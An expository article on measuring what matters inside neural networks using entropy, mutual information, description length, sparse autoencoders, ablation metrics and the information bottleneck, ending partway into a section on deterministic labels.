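# Information-theoretic and description-length criteria for what matters inside a neural network

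## What does it mean to measure importance inside a network in bits?

A neural network is a calculation that runs through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using coefficients, applies a simple nonlinear step (often replacing negative values with zero), and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the coefficients, called weights or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The lists change with the input, and the list that one layer computes for one input position is called an activation.

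A language model is a network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next.

One activation can hold far more information than a single prediction requires. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, computes 768 numbers per layer for each token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) assumes seven bits per number in a worked example, which gives a total of 5,376 bits. Naming one of the model's 50,257 possible tokens takes fewer than 16 bits. The comparison is rough, because the model outputs a whole distribution over tokens and later positions also use the activation, but the gap is wide enough to raise the question of what the other bits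 are for.

Anyone who looks inside a network will find regularities, and an unknown share of them, perhaps most, will be irrelevant to what the network does. Text reflects countless statistical relationships in the world that produced it, and a finite network cannot learn to exploit them all. Many of the unexploited relationships will show up in the network's activations anyway, because activations are transformations of the text. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes this argument and adds that computing a function with several neurons (single entries in a layer's list) also creates by-products, which are other combinations of the same neurons that no later step depends on. The obvious way to sort the relevant regularities from the irrelevant ones is to measure how much disrupting each one damages next-token predictions.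 The alternative is to count bits, either the bits of information that an activation carries about something or the bits needed to describe it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a variable X as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values X can take. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about X before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads one time in five has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stays consistent when someone breaks one choice into two successive ones. He did not rest much on the proof, though. For him the real justification lay in what followed from the definition.

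Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in a hundred. The report leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty fell,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

which here is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. The numbers are Shannon's, from an example about a noisy channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, and he used them to warn against a shortcut. With 1% of the digits wrong, it is tempting to think that 990 bits get through each second. But the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that ignorance costs another 71 bits. On a channel so noisy that it transmits nothing, half the digits would still come out right by luck, and the shortcut would credit it with 500 bits a second.

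Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that relabelling X by any one-to-one function leaves the mutual information unchanged. For example, a friend who always writes "tails" for heads and "heads" for tails is as informative as one who reports the flips correctly. This property matters for networks because a layer could scramble its input so thoroughly that no one could decode it in practice, but as long as the scrambling was one-to-one, the layer's mutual information with the input would not drop.

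According to the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Xie, in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, summarizes it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". If a second friend hears only the first friend's report and passes it on with a 1% error rate of his own, his version carries about 0.86 bits about the coin, down from 0.919 in the first friend's report.

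The layers of a network form such a chain because each one computes its output from the layer before. Once a layer has lost some information about the input, no later layer can recover it. In a language model, this holds for all positions taken together, but a single position can gain information from the others through attention, the operation that connects positions. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the information that later layers can carry, and they may not use the bits that reach them. The information bottleneck, a rule for compressing one variable while keeping information about another, uses only these quantities.

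### Code length and the two-part code

Bits also measure the length of a message. Reporting an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so heads on a fair coin takes one bit, and three heads in a row, which has probability 1/8, takes three. The length depends on the probability because short codewords are scarce. There are only two binary strings of length one and four of length two, and using a short string rules out every longer string that starts with it, since the receiver must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. To keep messages short on average, a sender should give the short codewords to the likely events. In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths exactly equal to −log₂ p. They average 1.75 bits a letter, which is the entropy of the source,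 compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the probabilities.

Every code implies a probability distribution, and vice versa. Language models already train on a code length in this sense, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token.

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) explains how to base a theory of learning on this idea. It compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from flips of a fair coin, and the chance that a code fixed in advance will shorten it by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern. It can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits, because a coin with that bias has an entropy of 0.72 bits per flip.

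To get that saving the receiver has to know the bias, and the sender has to pay for telling him. A two-part code counts both costs:

L(model) + L(data given model).

For the lopsided sequence, the model can be the number of 1s, which takes about 14 bits to state, and the digits then take about 7,200. A model that treats every digit as a fair flip takes almost no bits to state but leaves 10,000 bits of data to send. If the model instead lists the whole sequence, there is no data left to send, but the model takes 10,000 bits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the shortest total, which penalises memorising without a separate rule against it.

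The total description length depends on the code used for models, and Grünwald acknowledges that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Refined versions of MDL remove this arbitrariness for many statistical models, but not all. MDL also defines "noise" unusually, as the bits left over once the model is fixed, so data that look like noise under one model may be highly regular under another. Those bits count as noise whether or not anything downstream depends on them.

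Textbook MDL codes are lossless, meaning that the receiver recovers the data exactly. Activations are real numbers, and recovering a real number exactly could take infinitely many bits, so a practical code for activations needs a tolerance, the largest error that the receiver will accept. For example, a long run of fair coin flips takes 1 bit per flip to encode exactly, but only 0.919 bits if the receiver accepts errors in 1% of the flips, and 0.53 if it accepts errors in 10%. For a network, we must also choose what the tolerance applies to. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who use description length to score dictionaries of activations, apply it to either the error in the rebuilt activation or the change in the model's prediction loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. These two measures can differ greatly, because an error that is tiny as a distance can change the loss a lot if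 it falls along a direction that later layers depend on.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

To describe a network briefly, we need suitable units, and neurons are poor ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads and whole layers are not natural units either.

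A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations. It approximates each activation x as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 measures how strongly that direction is active on this input. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The encoder computes all the strengths in one step, by multiplying x by a matrix, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Later designs enforce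 sparsity differently. For example, the BatchTopK SAEs that Ayonrinde and colleagues trained in 2024 drop the second term and fix the average number of active features instead.

Neither term refers to what the rest of the model does with x. Bricken and colleagues noted that a feature could therefore, in theory, reflect structure in the training data "without any relevance to the network's function". They tested for this with ablation, which means removing a component or direction and observing what changes downstream. One of their features was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. They ran a text through the model up to the layer in question, computed the feature strengths, subtracted this feature's contribution across the whole text, and ran the rest of the model as usual. Predictions of Arabic-script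 tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share.

An ablation replaces a component's value with something else, such as zero, the component's average value or a random one, so a finding of "no effect" always depends on the replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid choosing a replacement activation by ablating pieces of the weights. They also use a stricter test, under which a piece counts as unneeded for an input only if removing all or part of it, alone or along with any other unneeded pieces, leaves the output intact.

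### Present, cheap to describe, used

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* separates "features of the activations", which describe the activations in the fewest bits, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. The post suggests looking for features of the model by asking which decomposition gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model. Mutual information shows only that information is present, which is a weaker property than being either kind of feature.

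The three differ in a toy example where a layer's activation consists of twenty binary values. Ten are copies of one fair coin flip. The other ten are separate flips, and the next layer depends on only one of these.

Something is present in the activations if they carry information about it. The activation has 11 bits of mutual information with the eleven flips, so all eleven are present. In real networks, researchers often test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Presence is still necessary for use, because a layer cannot depend on information that never reaches it.

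The block of ten copies is the most efficient structure to describe, since one bit gives all ten values. Suppose a sender can send only one bit, and the receiver guesses whatever he is not told. If the bit describes the copied flip, the receiver gets 15 of the 20 values right on average. If it describes the flip that the next layer depends on, he gets 10.5 right on average. A code that had to be short would therefore keep the copies and drop the flip that matters to the next layer. That result depends on what the code describes. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions, but of different objects. SAEs describe activations, while the method of Bushnaq and colleagues describes the weights that matter on a given input. They regard even a short description of those weights as only a proxy for a short description of the computation itself.

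Structure is used if altering it changes what the model computes later. By that standard, only one flip in the toy layer is used. The ten copies are regular but causally inert, because setting them all to zero would change nothing downstream. The flip that matters carries one bit and takes one bit to send, as does each of the nine unused flips, so counting bits in this layer alone could not identify it.

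## Why look beyond next-token predictions for a measure of importance?

To measure how much part of a network matters to its predictions, researchers run the model on some text and record its probabilities for each next token. Then they replace all or part of the activation at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new probabilities with the old ones. To test a whole dictionary, they replace each activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. To test one feature, they subtract only its contribution, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic-script feature.

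There are two common ways to score the change. One is the rise in cross-entropy, the model's training loss averaged over the text. (Perplexity is e raised to this average.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the altered probabilities q with the original ones p, whatever the text says next:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. An intervention that helps on some tokens and hurts on others can leave the average cross-entropy unchanged, but the KL divergence is zero only if the probabilities are the same. With natural logarithms both come out in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. So prediction damage is also a number of bits, but they are bits about the model's output.

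### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge by itself, so papers on SAEs often rescale it. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the standard formula:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, H* is the cross-entropy after replacing the activations with their reconstructions, and H₀ is the cross-entropy after setting the activations to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstructions don't increase the cross-entropy, and 0 means they are no better than zeros.

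The score depends heavily on H₀. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 3.11 nats, and SAE reconstructions add 0.089 nats. If zeroing the activations raised the loss to 13 nats, the SAE would recover 99.1% of the loss. If a less disruptive baseline raised it only to 5 nats, the same SAE would recover 95.3%, and its apparent shortfall would be about five times as large. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation as its baseline because zeros can push the later layers far outside their normal range, which raises H₀ and therefore the score of any reconstruction.

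Ablations of single components have the same problem. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats replacing a component's value with zero, an average or its value on another input as different doses of one intervention. If a neuron's value is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, setting it to 3 removes the signal, but setting it to 0 gives the later layers an exaggerated version of "false".

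A feature's measured importance also depends on the token at which it is measured. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens in a test text, and researchers usually measure its effect where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, so that their features corresponded, and found that a feature was most active at the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Apparent differences between the SAEs in how much a feature mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements, but this fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens.

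Better conventions can fix these problems. The complaints that follow would remain even if everyone agreed on a baseline and a token.

### Redundant copies

Ablating a component may do little damage because something else can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known example in the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. The model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

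Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if we only examine components one at a time in the intact model. They propose removing the main heads first, then looking for components whose ablation has become more damaging. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found that most of the compensating neurons were already working against the main signal, in proportion to its strength, and that ablation reduced this opposition. On either account, the effect of a single ablation understates the component's contribution.

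Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found the same problem with single units. He trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units compute "A and B" or "A and not B", where A and B are values between 0 and 1. One first-layer unit separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output, or flipping its B value, changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which would normally count as evidence that the unit does nothing. But many units carry this distinction, and when Oskin removed the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, the loss rose 148 times as much as it did for a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. These ratios show that the model uses the directions, but not how much they matter in absolute terms, since removing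 a random direction may barely change the loss.

Oskin measured the shared direction's importance by its effect on the loss, just as he did for the single units. Redundancy is therefore a reason not to ablate units one at a time, but it doesn't give us a reason to stop using predictions to measure importance.

### Rare and delayed effects

Averaging the loss over all tokens hides large effects on rare ones. Arabic script was 0.13% of the training tokens in the work of Bricken and colleagues. If an ablation raised the loss by one nat on every one of those tokens and did not change it on any others, the average loss would rise by 0.0013 nats, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

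*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small language models can still define rare words after quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Two quantised models had nearly the same perplexity, but LFM2.5-1.2B (perplexity 24.8) defined 60.4% of the words, while Qwen2.5-1.5B (perplexity 25.0) defined 29.1%. Since these are different models, some of the gap may have existed before quantisation. But *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) finds that quantisation and pruning (deleting weights) remove rare answers first, and that aggregate scores understate the loss because common knowledge dominates them.

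Similarly, a failure affects perplexity less when the sequence is longer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), models must copy either a string of zeros or a string of zeros that ends in a 1. As the strings get longer, the probability of correctly copying the string that ends in a 1 collapses, yet its perplexity approaches that of the all-zero string.

Other effects appear only several tokens later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets. When they replaced Gemma-3-27B's activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme, the model ended its second line on the new rhyme in 63% of samples. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break, so a measurement at the next token could easily miss the effect. The same replacement did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although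 a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the line break in those models too.

An average over the whole text includes delayed effects, but it dilutes both delayed and rare effects. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, instead add up an intervention's estimated effect on the current prediction and on several later ones. One could go further and ask what information an activation carries about all the text that follows.

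### The same loss in a stronger model

Comparing loss increases between models is also risky, because a model can achieve most of its reduction in loss with simple patterns. *Dmitry's Koan*, a post about precision in interpretability, points out that statistics of three- or four-token sequences account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Those statistics don't explain the Llama model. Most of what distinguishes a strong model affects only the last few tenths of a nat, so we could destroy a large share of its mechanisms and still leave enough to handle the common cases. The same increase in loss may therefore reflect much more damage in a strong model than in a weak one.

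*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports figures for Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, that let us compare the loss added by SAE reconstructions with the differences in loss between model sizes. The 70-million-parameter model has a loss of 4.54 nats and the 160-million-parameter model 3.95. SAE reconstructions add 0.16 nats to the larger model's loss, which undoes about a quarter of its advantage over the smaller one. The gap is narrower between the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at 3.19 nats, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at 2.97. Reconstructions add 0.24 nats to the loss of the 6.9-billion model, which makes it slightly worse than the intact 1.4-billion model, about a fifth of its size. It would still score 98% on loss recovered if zeroing the activations gave a loss of 13 nats.

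We get a better sense of how badly a model is damaged if we translate its loss into the size, or the training compute, of an intact model that performs equally badly. But this doesn't measure how much structure was lost, and researchers rarely have the family of models needed for the comparison.

### Features that change while perplexity holds

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether a model's internal activations can change while its predictions stay about as good. He rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits. For each model, he ran the original and rounded versions on the same text, encoded both sets of activations with one SAE trained on the original, and computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's strengths before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was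 "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5.

| Model | Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | +371% | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
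| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Rounding to 7 bits improved Gemma's perplexity but degraded nearly a fifth of its active features. Rounding to 6 bits degraded almost half of them, and perplexity rose by 4% or fell by 3.5%, depending on how much context the model had during the test. At neither setting did any of Gemma's features degrade badly enough to count as damaged.

I would not rely on the improvement in perplexity. Before rounding, Gemma's perplexity was 459 in Duan's main test and 46 with longer contexts, compared with about 22 on the text used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, so the model was already predicting unusually badly. The larger problem is that Duan did not test whether Gemma uses the features that changed. Features that never became very active were the most likely to degrade. Perhaps rounding did real damage that perplexity did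 not reflect, or perhaps perplexity did not get worse because many of the degraded features had little effect.

### The case for predictions

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights only to improve its predictions. If some structure in the activations affects no output on any input, it is hard to say in what sense it matters in the model. A measure that ranks such structure highly seems to describe the data or the dictionary rather than the network.

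Some evidence suggests that prediction loss can identify the more reproducible features. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing many of the features that fail to recur changes the loss only modestly, while removing far fewer of the recurring ones increases it much more.

Training a network to predict tokens can produce features that seem useless for predicting the next one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. They identify three routes by which training can shape an activation. The activation may help the prediction at its own position, it may help predictions at later positions that use it through attention,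 or it may arise because all positions share the same weights, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at the others. All three routes start from a prediction error somewhere in the sequence. In a network trained on the board game Othello, the first route made no clear contribution to how the network represented squares with no bearing on the next legal move, but the other two did.

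I think this reply works against any criterion that ignores outputs entirely, but it proves less than it seems to. Shared weights can leave a feature at a position where nothing ever reads it, so a feature learned for prediction may still go unused there. Having no effect on the output for any input is also a much stronger condition than causing no visible change in average test loss, which is what researchers usually measure. A perfectly dormant backup head meets the stronger condition as long as the model is intact, but anyone planning to edit the model would still want to know about it.

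Lowering the loss is also too lenient a test of importance if we want to understand how a model works in general. As *Dmitry's Koan* observes, a circuit that memorises one training example, or one obscure quotation, lowers the loss a little. Few people would demand that an explanation of the network include every such circuit.

The complaints about redundancy, rarity, delay and scale are reasons not to use average next-token loss as the only measure, but they are all compatible with caring only about outputs. We can ablate shared directions, report rare cases separately, or follow an effect over many tokens. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), for example, includes SAEs trained to preserve the model's probabilities for later tokens rather than to reconstruct the activation accurately.

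Criteria that use no predictions at all depart further from next-token prediction. Examples are the mutual information between an activation and the input, and the length of a code that rebuilds the activation to a fixed numerical tolerance. Either can be high for structure that no later layer uses, like the ten copied coin flips in the toy layer. Whether the information bottleneck uses predictions depends on the relevance variable, which the user must choose. If that variable is the next token, the bottleneck still measures prediction and can still undervalue whatever is rare or delayed.

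## How does the information bottleneck say what a representation should keep?

Shannon's theory counts the bits in a message regardless of what the receiver needs them for. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal X as the information X provides about a second variable, Y. The user has to supply Y, which is called the relevance variable. For example, a recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript. If Y is the transcript, a good summary of the recording keeps the words and drops the voice, but if Y is the speaker's identity, the summary needs to keep the voice.

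### The objective

The method looks for a summary T of X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T carries about X, which should be low. The second is the number of bits that T carries about Y, which should be high, and β sets how many extra bits about X are worth keeping to gain one more bit about Y. At β = 0 the best summary gives every input the same value. As β grows, T keeps finer distinctions between inputs, as long as they bear on Y.

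We choose an encoder p(t|x), the probability of each summary t given each input x. The encoder may be random, which allows T to carry a fraction of a bit about X. We penalize I(X;T) rather than the entropy of T because random noise from the encoder raises the entropy but adds no information about X.

The encoder must also satisfy a Markov condition, meaning that T depends on Y only through the input X. By the data-processing inequality, T then cannot carry more information about Y than X does, or more than T carries about X. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that keeping nothing is therefore optimal when β ≤ 1, because β times the information T carries about Y never exceeds the information it carries about X.

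### Rate-distortion theory and sufficient statistics

The bottleneck grew out of rate-distortion theory, which studies the fewest bits needed to describe X within a given average error. To measure that error, one must first choose a distortion function d(x,t). Tishby and colleagues objected that if this choice is arbitrary, so is the choice of which features to keep. Squared error, for instance, favours the directions along which X varies most.

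In the bottleneck, the choice of Y determines the distortion. It is KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), which measures how much worse our probabilities for Y become if we know only t instead of x. Its average is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the relevant information that the summary loses. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) describes an equivalent coding problem. A sender observes X and sends a message to a receiver, who assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value, as in a language model's training loss.

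The second related concept is the minimal sufficient statistic. A summary T is sufficient for Y if it loses no information about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and it is minimal if no other sufficient summary carries less information about X. When X has finitely many values, we can build one by merging all inputs that imply the same probabilities for Y, but if no two inputs do, this merges nothing. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents the bottleneck as a response to this problem, because exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions. The bottleneck can merge inputs that imply similar probabilities for Y, and β controls how similar they have to be.

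### The equations and the algorithm

Tishby and colleagues proved that an optimal encoder satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] exp(−β KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))),

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x),

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t).

According to the first equation, an input is likely to get the summary t if t is common and implies probabilities for Y similar to those the input implies. Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x add up to one. The second equation gives the overall frequency of each summary, and the third averages the probabilities for Y over the inputs that share a summary. The equations do not give the encoder directly, because the right-hand side of the first one depends on it.

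The algorithm therefore starts with an arbitrary encoder, computes p(t) and p(y|t) from it, puts these into the first equation to get a new encoder, and repeats. Each step lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged, and that quantity cannot fall below zero, so the process converges, but it may converge to a solution that is only locally best. The corresponding algorithm for rate-distortion theory, which keeps the distortion function fixed, always reaches the global optimum. The bottleneck algorithm also needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, which Tishby and colleagues assume is available.

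### An example with two bits

Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and Y is a copy of A with a 10% chance of being wrong. A coin with a 10% chance of heads has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so X carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about Y.

| What T contains | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 1.7 | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.531 | 0.097 | −0.593 |
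| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.531 | 1.097 | 0.407 |
| A, with 16% flips | 0.366 | 0.225 | −0.018 | −0.311 |

Lower values are better. If the encoder must keep or drop each bit whole, it should drop both until β reaches 1/0.531, or about 1.88, and keep A after that. But at β = 1.7 the last row has the lowest value, so part of A is already worth keeping.

Zaidi and colleagues give the exact solution for this kind of problem, which is to copy A and flip the copy with some probability q. The copy then keeps 1 − H(q) bits about X and gives 1 − H(0.1 + 0.8q) bits about Y, where H is the entropy of a coin with the given bias. An exact copy of A keeps one bit about X and gives 0.531 bits about Y. A very noisy copy gives little information about Y in total, but almost 0.64 bits for each bit it keeps about X. Soft encoders therefore start to keep some of A at β = 1/0.64, or about 1.56, which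 matches a formula from Wu and colleagues for the smallest β at which it is worth keeping any information. As β rises, the best encoder adds less noise, flipping A 16% of the time at β = 1.7 and about 0.6% of the time at β = 3.

No value of β makes B worth keeping, because information about B increases the penalty without helping to predict Y. Yet X alone doesn't distinguish A from B. Similarly, in the toy layer with the ten copied flips, a bottleneck with the next layer's output as Y would keep the one flip that the next layer depends on, but only because choosing that Y already determines what matters.

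When β is below the threshold, a weak relationship can look like no relationship at all. For a 20% error rate, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels, and at any β below 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing. Smaller networks needed an even higher β. With very noisy labels, the threshold can be around 500. A bottleneck may therefore discard information because β is too low, so we should try a range of values before concluding that the information is irrelevant.

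When several aspects of X are related to Y, they tend to enter the summary one at a time as β rises. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best summary is a set of linear projections of X with noise added. Each direction enters once β exceeds 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of its variance that remains once Y is known. A direction with a small variance can therefore enter before one with a large variance, if Y predicts it better. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) reports that, beyond the Gaussian case, each transition to a richer summary adds a new nonlinear component of the correlation between X and Y, weaker than the ones before.

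### The variational bottleneck

Until 2016, researchers could solve the bottleneck only for small discrete problems and Gaussian ones. For data such as images, no one knows the joint distribution, and the sums over all inputs are too long to compute. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can be trained to optimize.

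They maximise I(T;Y) − γ I(X;T), which is the original objective with γ = 1/β. (They and many later authors write β for γ, so in their papers a large β means more compression.) The exact benefit depends on p(y|t), which is too hard to compute, so they train a second network, the decoder, to supply an approximation q(y|t). Any decoder gives a lower bound:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)].

H(Y) is a constant of the data, so raising the bound means training the decoder to predict Y from T. The price has a similar problem, because it depends on how often each t occurs over all inputs. They replace that distribution with a simple fixed one, r(t), and get an upper bound:

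I(X;T) ≤ E[KL(p(t|x)‖r(t))].

Training then minimises the average of −log q(y|t) + γ KL(p(t|x)‖r(t)) over the examples. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each input, and T is the mean plus Gaussian noise scaled by the spread. The noise comes from outside the network, so ordinary gradient training works. To pass more information, the encoder has to move the means apart or shrink the noise, and either change raises the KL term.

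On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came when the bound on I(X;T) was between about 10 and 100 bits, although naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Either the networks kept much irrelevant detail or the bound was loose, and we can't determine which from the bound alone.

The method has not become a standard way to train language models. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IBNorm* that explicit bottleneck objectives add too much computation and constrain the architecture. Recent work such as *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the objective's two terms in language models that others have trained, though how accurately they can be estimated is a separate question.

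### Adding noise to a trained network

The same bounds can show which parts of an existing network's activations matter for its output. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, take an image classifier, leave its weights alone and replace the activation R at one layer with

T = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. Each entry of R has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the entry passes through intact, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise. For each image, they adjust all the λ values together to keep the classifier's loss on the correct class low while letting through as few bits as possible. Adding up the bits at each location gives a map of the image. In a picture of monkeys, the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got almost none.

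These figures are upper bounds because the calculation treats the entries of R as independent. The classifier therefore does not need information from a region that scores zero. But Schulz and colleagues note that the classifier might still use that information without the added noise. This could happen with redundant regions, because the method can save bits by replacing one of them with noise even if the intact network relies on both.

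*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same technique to language models and scores each input token. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply it to GPT-2's attention heads and the connections between components. Each head gets one λ for a whole task, and Y is the model's own output. The training therefore penalises both changes in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and the information let through. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit for the task.

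On the task with Mary, John and the drink, this method was better than three others at recovering the heads that earlier researchers had identified. In a second task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The method did worse on this task than ACDC, which removes connections one by one, particularly when the circuit had to be small.

Bian and colleagues also tested each half of the objective by removing it. On the first task, removing the information penalty made the results slightly worse, while removing the output term made them much worse, so the effect on predictions matters more here. The information penalty still helps, since penalizing the number of heads instead gave clearly worse circuits on the second task, except very small ones.

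### When Y is a deterministic function of X

In the two-bit example, Y was a noisy copy of A. The method behaves differently when there is no noise, so that X determines Y. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) argue in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that most real classification problems are like this, because each input has one correct label. Even if the labels are noisy, a training set that contains each input only once cannot reveal the noise. Interpretability researchers will often face the same situation, since a network's later layers are usually deterministic functions of its earlier ones. For example, if X is a layer's whole activation and Y is the class the network picks, X determines Y.

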